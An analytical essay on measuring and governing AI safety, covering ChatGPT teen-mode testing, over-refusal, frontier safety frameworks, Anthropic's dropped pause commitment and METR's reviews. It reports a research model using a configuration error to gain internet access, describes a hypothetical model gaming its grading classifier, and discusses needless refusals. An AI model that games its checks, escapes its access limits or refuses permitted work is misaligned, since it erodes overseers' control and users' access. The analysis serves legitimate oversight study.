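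To check the alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and posed as teenagers in crisis. Their messages were explicit from the first few exchanges, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after. The two that came after the launch each arrived within an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

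OpenAI disputes this, saying that linking takes several hours and that much of the testing was over before the alerts were active (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The company told the institute that the delay was about three hours, then added this to a help page. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for more than three hours and some for less, and it stands by its conclusion.

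OpenAI's objection is a good answer to part of the evidence. An account that testers had linked an hour earlier shows little about how the alerts normally work, although parents in that position would have believed that they were protected. The objection is less convincing for accounts linked earlier. The institute doesn't say how many of these there were, but suppose there were only six. If the system sent an alert in a share p of such cases, the chance of no alerts in six tests would be (1 − p)^6, which is below 5 per cent when p exceeds about 0.39. Even six accounts without an alert would therefore be hard to reconcile with a system that usually works, provided the tests were reasonably independent.

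The institute's explanation is less certain. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history of sensitive conversations, but they had also been linked for weeks, and either fact could explain the alerts. To test the two explanations separately, testers could link a new set of accounts, wait several days, fill half with homework questions and half with sensitive ones, and then send the same message from every account.

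OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing, from its own records, the share of serious disclosures that led to an alert and the typical delay. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had listed both as unknowns in August. False alerts matter too. One of the invented teenagers in the tests had an abusive father, and an alert sent to such a father could put a real child in danger.

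The two sides also disagree about crisis hotlines. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted some kind of help. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 per cent of its replies to these prompts before the teen mode launched and 23 per cent afterwards, while the share that encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. OpenAI replies that its much larger data show more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period. These findings could both be true, because the total can rise if more teenagers use ChatGPT or more of them are in distress, even as each one becomes less likely to see a hotline number. The institute admits that the underlying model may have changed between its two rounds of tests, so it can't attribute the fall to the teen mode. It also didn't measure how closely its raters agreed.

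Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes. The funding doesn't seem to have made its evaluation more lenient in this case.

### Results that arrive late

Feedback helps only if it describes the system now running. Suppose a team releases a fix on a Monday and the audit takes two weeks. In the meantime, a manager sees last month's figure, assumes the fix has failed and tightens the output filter. When the audit arrives, nobody can tell which change caused the improvement, and the filter may be blocking safe answers for no benefit. The team can avoid this by labeling every conversation with the system version that produced it and waiting for one complete audit before making another change, unless people are getting hurt.

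The date of a change also needs checking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* announced alerts for eating disorders in August 2026, but the institute found that they went live on 10 September. A comparison starting from the announcement would have counted more than three weeks without the alerts as weeks with them. The Family Online Safety Institute had already found late enforcement of these controls in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

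### Overcorrection

A team that counts only unsafe replies will tend to make the system say less. If the invented fix raised needless refusals from 1 to 4 per cent of safe questions about doses, the system would turn away about 30,000 more people a week to prevent 1,200 unsafe conversations. That might still be worthwhile, but the team needs to know the number to decide. It should write an operational definition of a needless refusal, keep a fixed set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and set a separate trigger for refusals.

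A correction can go too far even when the model doesn't refuse. Of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that the institute's experts thought needed no crisis help, ChatGPT offered it in 27. One such referral does no harm, but a teenager who sees them constantly may stop reading them. Replies in the new teen mode were also about half as long, which the institute welcomed, but on matched prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a serious prompt contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint at that moment. Afterwards, only 13 per cent did. A safety score could easily miss all of these changes, so somebody has to read whole replies from both versions side by side.

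### Harm that moves elsewhere

Fixing one failure can leave related failures unchanged or make them worse. Common Sense Media tested four leading chatbots and acknowledged that companies had worked on suicide prevention, but it found failures with anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. In the teen-mode tests, the share of replies that named a hotline rose from 4 to 58 per cent for substance use but fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression, and an average over all subjects would have hidden both changes.

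Harm can move between groups of users too. Protections for teenagers don't help a 13-year-old who registers as an adult. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never switched on the teen mode. OpenAI says its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so a seven-day test can't rule out that the mode would have switched on later.

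For the hypothetical assistant, a side effect of the correction is most likely to appear under the separate label for doses that are too low, because training that penalizes excessive doses may teach the model to lower every dose it gives. The team should measure how often related labels occur, and break the results down by language, age group and conversation length. It could also ask a sample of people who were refused an answer what they did next.

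### Training on the measure of success

Results are most misleading when the same classifier is used to train the model and to grade it. Suppose the hypothetical company rewards its model whenever the dosing classifier raises no flag. The model may learn correct doses, or it may learn to write "two spoonfuls", which the classifier doesn't recognise. The next audit of flagged conversations finds 180 unsafe ones, down from 1,800, an apparent fall of 90 per cent. If the total number of unsafe conversations, flagged or not, has fallen from 2,000 to 1,500, the real fall is 25 per cent and the classifier's recall has dropped to 12 per cent.

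OpenAI's mental-health work carries some of this risk because the company used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. The clinicians are a partial check, but they belong to the same network as the people who wrote ideal replies for training, and OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether any of them did both jobs.

The remedy is a held-out measure, one that developers don't use to train the model, filter its answers or choose between versions. For the dosing team, this could be a second classifier built from other pharmacists' labels, together with human audits of unflagged conversations. Held-out measures become less reliable with repeated use. If engineers try 20 versions and release the one that scores best on the held-out test, part of that score is luck, and the team needs new questions to find out how much. Outside testers are also valuable because a developer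 can't train on prompts it has never seen.

### New failures, new categories

Each round of checking reveals failures that the original list didn't include. In 2025 OpenAI named emotional reliance, mental-health emergencies and sycophancy as areas for improvement. It named sycophancy after an update that spring made its model flatter users. By October it had added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. The next February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new evaluations that simulate long conversations, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* included the company's first tests specifically for users under 18.

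In the institute's assessment, a tester described signs of psychosis to ChatGPT, then asked it to forget everything because it was a joke. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but also removed the disclosures from its memory. A tester who scored only the wording of the reply might have passed it. The institute wants OpenAI to treat such a request as a safety event, which would mean defining it, counting it and deciding how the system should respond.

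In the invented company, the pharmacists notice that some parents leave the conversation when the assistant asks for the unit of a child's weight. No label covers this, because the assistant has said nothing wrong. The team adds the label "abandoned after a safety question" and applies it to conversations from both before and after the fix. If 2 per cent of parents left at that point before the fix and 9 per cent leave now, the team should change the question next, perhaps by replacing it with two buttons marked "kg" and "lb".

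## Writing internal policies that govern the process

By now the hypothetical dosing team has a definition of an unsafe dose, a weekly audit, two triggers and a short list of people who can switch answers off. If these arrangements are only habits, they may disappear when the lead pharmacist leaves or a launch runs late. A written policy makes them duties that somebody else can check. AI developers and their customers write several kinds of policy, and people can easily look for a rule in the wrong one.

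### Four documents and the people they bind

A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The model learns to follow it only imperfectly through training, but the staff who train and grade the model have to follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement.

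A company can count violations of either document. OpenAI already looks for Model Spec violations in real conversations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training methods or data that conflict with the constitution. But failures of judgement are harder to count than broken rules. Two raters would usually agree on whether a model asked for a child's weight, but they could easily disagree on whether it showed enough concern for the parent. A company that prefers principles still needs to define the failures it wants to measure in specific, observable terms.

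A usage policy binds users and business customers by listing what they may not do with the model. It defines what classifiers should detect and gives reviewers grounds for suspending an account. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, Anthropic changed its policy and its filter together to stop people using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The filter was needed to enforce the new rule, and the policy had to state the rule so that people who were blocked could know what they had done wrong.

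A frontier safety framework binds the developer and sets out which protections each dangerous capability or risk requires. It therefore depends on tests of the capabilities and risks, and of the protections. Anthropic's framework covers only catastrophic risks, and the company addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A deployer's internal rules bind its staff and cover which uses it has approved, who oversees them and who may change the system.

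| Document | Whom it binds | What the company has to measure | Does it cover the invented unsafe dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | The model and the staff who train it | Share of replies that violate it | Yes, as a mistake for the developer to correct |
| Usage policy | Users and business customers | Share of violations found, and share of innocent users blocked | No, because the parent broke no rule |
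| Frontier safety framework | The developer | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of protections | No, because the harm is not catastrophic |
| Deployer's rules | The deployer's staff | Failure rates in its own service | Yes, if the deployer has written a rule for it |

### Deployers' rules and the gap in US bank guidance

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for much longer than most companies have used chatbots. In the United States, the main guidance from 2011 was SR 11-7. According to Srivastava, supervisors expect banks under such guidance to validate a model before use, monitor it, compare its predictions with what happened, and document decisions to change it. Regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, and Srivastava reports that a footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models.

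A bank's credit-scoring formula can therefore fall under the guidance while the chatbot that explains a refusal to the customer does not. The exclusion leaves the bank to write its own rules for the chatbot, though other laws still apply. The bank could reasonably start from the same four duties. Validation would need the most adjustment because a chatbot, unlike a scoring formula, may give different answers to the same input.

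The list of approved uses could follow Srivastava's method, in which a named authority approves each use for a limited period and with conditions. The method also classifies each use by the harm it could do without safeguards, so adding a safeguard does not lower the class. For the invented assistant, dosing questions would stay in the highest class even after the company added a good filter. Otherwise the team could cite the filter to justify cutting back the audits that show whether it works.

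A change-control policy needs to list the parts of the system it covers. For the hypothetical company, these are the model version, system prompt, tools, filter thresholds, medicines database and labelling guide, and any program that adds text to the model's input. xAI's failures with Grok came from an employee who bypassed review and from old code that nobody had listed as an instruction. The amount of review should also depend on the risk. One approver and a short test are enough for a new greeting, but a new model version needs the full audit. If the company rents its model, the contract should require the developer to give notice before replacing it, so that the company can test the replacement.

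### A clause that somebody can enforce

Suppose the hypothetical company's policy reads: "We continuously monitor dosing answers and may take appropriate action if we identify significant risks." The company could give unsafe doses in 10,000 conversations a week, do nothing about it, and still comply, because "may" makes action optional and the policy doesn't define "significant". An enforceable clause has seven parts.

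| Part | Invented clause | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of unsafe conversations, from the weekly audit | Managers choose the figure they prefer |
| Trigger | Above 0.03 per cent | People argue about what is "significant" |
| Action | Switch off answers about children's doses and run a larger audit; if that audit is also above the trigger, switch off all dosing answers | The team holds a meeting |
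| Owner | The lead pharmacist, or the chief risk officer if the pharmacist is away | Everyone waits for somebody else |
| Deadline | Children's answers on the same day; the larger audit within seven days | The audit drags on while people get hurt |
| Exception | The risk owner may exempt hospital wards where a pharmacist checks every dose, for up to 14 days, if the chief risk officer countersigns | Staff make informal exceptions |
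| Record | Both audits, the system version, the decision, the reasons and any exception, within two working days | Nobody can check later whether the company kept the rule |

With the vague sentence, a manager could quote the earlier audit's point estimate of 0.018 per cent and take no action. The clause requires the pharmacist to switch off answers about children's doses that day, because the audit's upper bound is 0.036 per cent.

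The company also has to decide what happens if nobody finishes the larger audit. Srivastava's design requirements include never treating an unresolved question as safe, so the clause should count an unfinished audit as a failed one. OpenAI applies the same principle to its research models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It also reports that OpenAI's most capable research models stop producing output if the Control Room becomes unavailable.

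Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a real commitment with several of these parts. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. The measure was a report comparing the two sets of findings, and the target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outside testing programmes it had run between April and September. Outsiders can see that Anthropic met the date, but the company itself judged the comparison. Missing the target would have had no specific consequence, since Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public aims and "not hard commitments".

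### What three developers have promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July, was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 2025, and tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match Californian and European requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

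| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Monitors on most internal and external use | Monitoring can lead to a revised safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
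| When protections must change | Planned protections at each capability threshold; a duty to delay in two situations | Before release at the "High" level; during development too at "Critical" | At a critical capability level, a safety case has to pass review before release |

None of these arrangements gives an outsider the final decision. Anthropic's policy comes closest to an internal check. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are already as risky. For other risk reports, they learn of the decision afterwards.

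The reports can also go out of date. Anthropic can publish a report up to 30 days after the date it covers and may not publish the next for another six months, so the latest report could describe the company as it was seven months earlier. The extra analyses reduce this problem, provided Anthropic recognises promptly that a new model is riskier.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a trigger for a capability. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

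(3 × 3)² = 81

Growth would have to reach about 81-fold, well above twice the usual ninefold. The baseline is the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to the research. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The definition is still much better than "dramatic acceleration" alone, because an evaluator with access to the company's data can use numbers to dispute its assessment.

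OpenAI acted on a capability threshold before it had proof that a model had crossed it, as it had with biological risks in 2025. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and evaluations from the previous few days.

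The Preparedness Framework is weaker on how well safeguards must work. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and that OpenAI has therefore not committed to much. In the dosing example, this would be like promising a filter without saying what share of unsafe doses it will block.

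OpenAI can also change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* points out. Anthropic's two duties to delay also depend on its rivals. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other applies if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither duty applies in a close race where one developer is careless, which is probably when outsiders would most want a delay.

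### How the frameworks scored in 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI's researchers gave each company a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

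The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, where a company could copy its peers without any new science. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. The study also criticises phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in promises about major steps such as pausing development.

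These scores measure documents, so a company with careful staff and a thin policy would score badly. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they scored whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. Their ideal comes from an earlier SaferAI framework, two of whose authors worked on the scoring, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose marks. The peer ceiling is less open to this objection because it includes only commitments that some company had already written. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34 per cent.

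The law may discourage better scores. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although, according to the study, it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that vague wording such as "may consider" is safer than committing to a number. Regulators could reduce this incentive by specifying what every framework must contain.

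### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had something close to an enforceable trigger. It defined capability levels and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

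On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which removed that unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally" because total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence the others.

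That argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not stop a rival from releasing a dangerous model a month later. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before anything had tested it. The promise was useful partly because it would bind the company when keeping it was difficult. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision.

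Dropping the binding promise to pause is also in some tension with Anthropic's own theory of influence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at Anthropic spread because talented recruits, customers and journalists ask other companies to match them. If that works, the promise might have spread too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could answer that rivals will copy a practice that requires little sacrifice, but not one that would make them lose their position. That is plausible, but it also means that the Race to the Top is weakest for the protections that require the most sacrifice, which are the ones the old promise covered.

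Anthropic kept a good record of the change. It publishes every version of the policy with a marked-up comparison and a list of changes, a practice the SaferAI study recommends for all developers so that outsiders can tell adaptation from weakening. Some of the listed changes weakened the policy and others strengthened it. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but a reader has to follow the whole list to see that the central promise has been removed.

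### What METR found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the company's main account of whether its protections are adequate. The argument in its misalignment section is based on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which covers Claude itself.

METR reviewed that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the internal version,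 they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is less reassuring than the headline conclusion. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, each more capable model weakens the argument, and Anthropic needs better evidence to reach the same conclusion. The invented assistant would be in a similar position if its injury count were low because it had few users.

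Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusions. A veto right still weakens outside review in general, because the public would not see a review that a company had blocked.

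METR had much better access for its next review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models of 15 July. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it judged that the risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

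Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold on 8 July, a week before the date METR refers to. The revision may have been a sensible clarification, but a company that can redefine a threshold shortly before measuring itself against it will invite suspicion. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy therefore requires a full outside review for any report that covers such models and leaves out information an outside researcher would need.

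Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to do this job, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with auditing, where similar ties would probably disqualify an accountant. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have financial interests in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, but it defines those relationships as family, romance or a shared home, so it allows friendships.

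Both reviews contain findings that Anthropic would not have chosen to publish, which counts against the charge that METR is too close to the company to be candid. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger. Amodei has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank supervisor represents a regulator that can order changes. METR can only publish, and it needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. Outside review has clearly improved what the public knows about Anthropic, but it has not given anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

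### The pauses of autumn 2026

Companies have nevertheless stopped work when no public rule clearly required it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now requires models and their safeguards to pass a review before they move from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

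On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

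These steps slowed Anthropic down soon after its stock market debut, which is evidence against the view that it dropped its promise so that it would never have to stop. As a policy, though, the training delay lacks several parts of an enforceable clause. It specifies an action and an earliest start date, January, but Amodei's explanation did not state what standard of security or alignment would allow training to start, or how the company would measure it. If training begins in January, outsiders will know that six weeks have passed but not whether Anthropic has met the standard.

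One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one generation of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a deception would probably produce a whistleblower. Anthropic could answer the question more directly by letting its embedded evaluators confirm the original schedule.

The size of the delay is also in dispute. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project, where he works, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. These views are compatible, because delaying one company's training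 run can set that company back a lot while barely changing when the industry reaches a given capability. The six weeks may be worthwhile for securing the weights before a more valuable model exists, but they do very little to slow the industry.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He prefers legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI improves itself. Either approach would move some of these decisions from company policy into law or treaty. Anthropic's policy itself says that third parties would probably be the best judges of whether a developer's safety argument is good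 enough.

### Which parts to fix and who should check them

The case for flexibility is strongest for test methods. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or overstate old ones. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly.

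That is a poor argument for leaving the consequences open. A company can update its tests every month and still promise in advance who will decide, by when, and what will happen if it can't show that a model is safe enough. It can also allow for a dangerous race in a written exception that has a time limit and requires a named person's approval. Such an exception would have let Anthropic keep its promise to pause and still respond to a reckless rival, although a company willing to invoke it whenever a competitor moved would gain little credibility.

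The hypothetical dosing company can commit to more than a frontier developer can, because it has a stable definition and plenty of data. Its policy fixes the trigger, action, owner and deadline, but lets the pharmacists improve their sampling methods. Nobody may loosen a definition or trigger while the measured rate is above the trigger. Any other change takes effect after 30 days, with the old and new wording shown side by side, so that staff have time to object. As at Anthropic, staff can report a breach anonymously and choose between recipients, one of whom does not answer to the officer responsible for the policy.

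The company asks a hospital that uses the assistant to appoint a pharmacist as an outside reviewer. The contract gives the pharmacist access to a random sample of audited conversations, with names removed, and the right to publish the failure rate without the company's approval. If the company withdraws access, the hospital can end the contract. The hospital might still keep quiet about a problem to avoid embarrassment, so the pharmacist reports to its patient-safety committee rather than the manager who bought the product.
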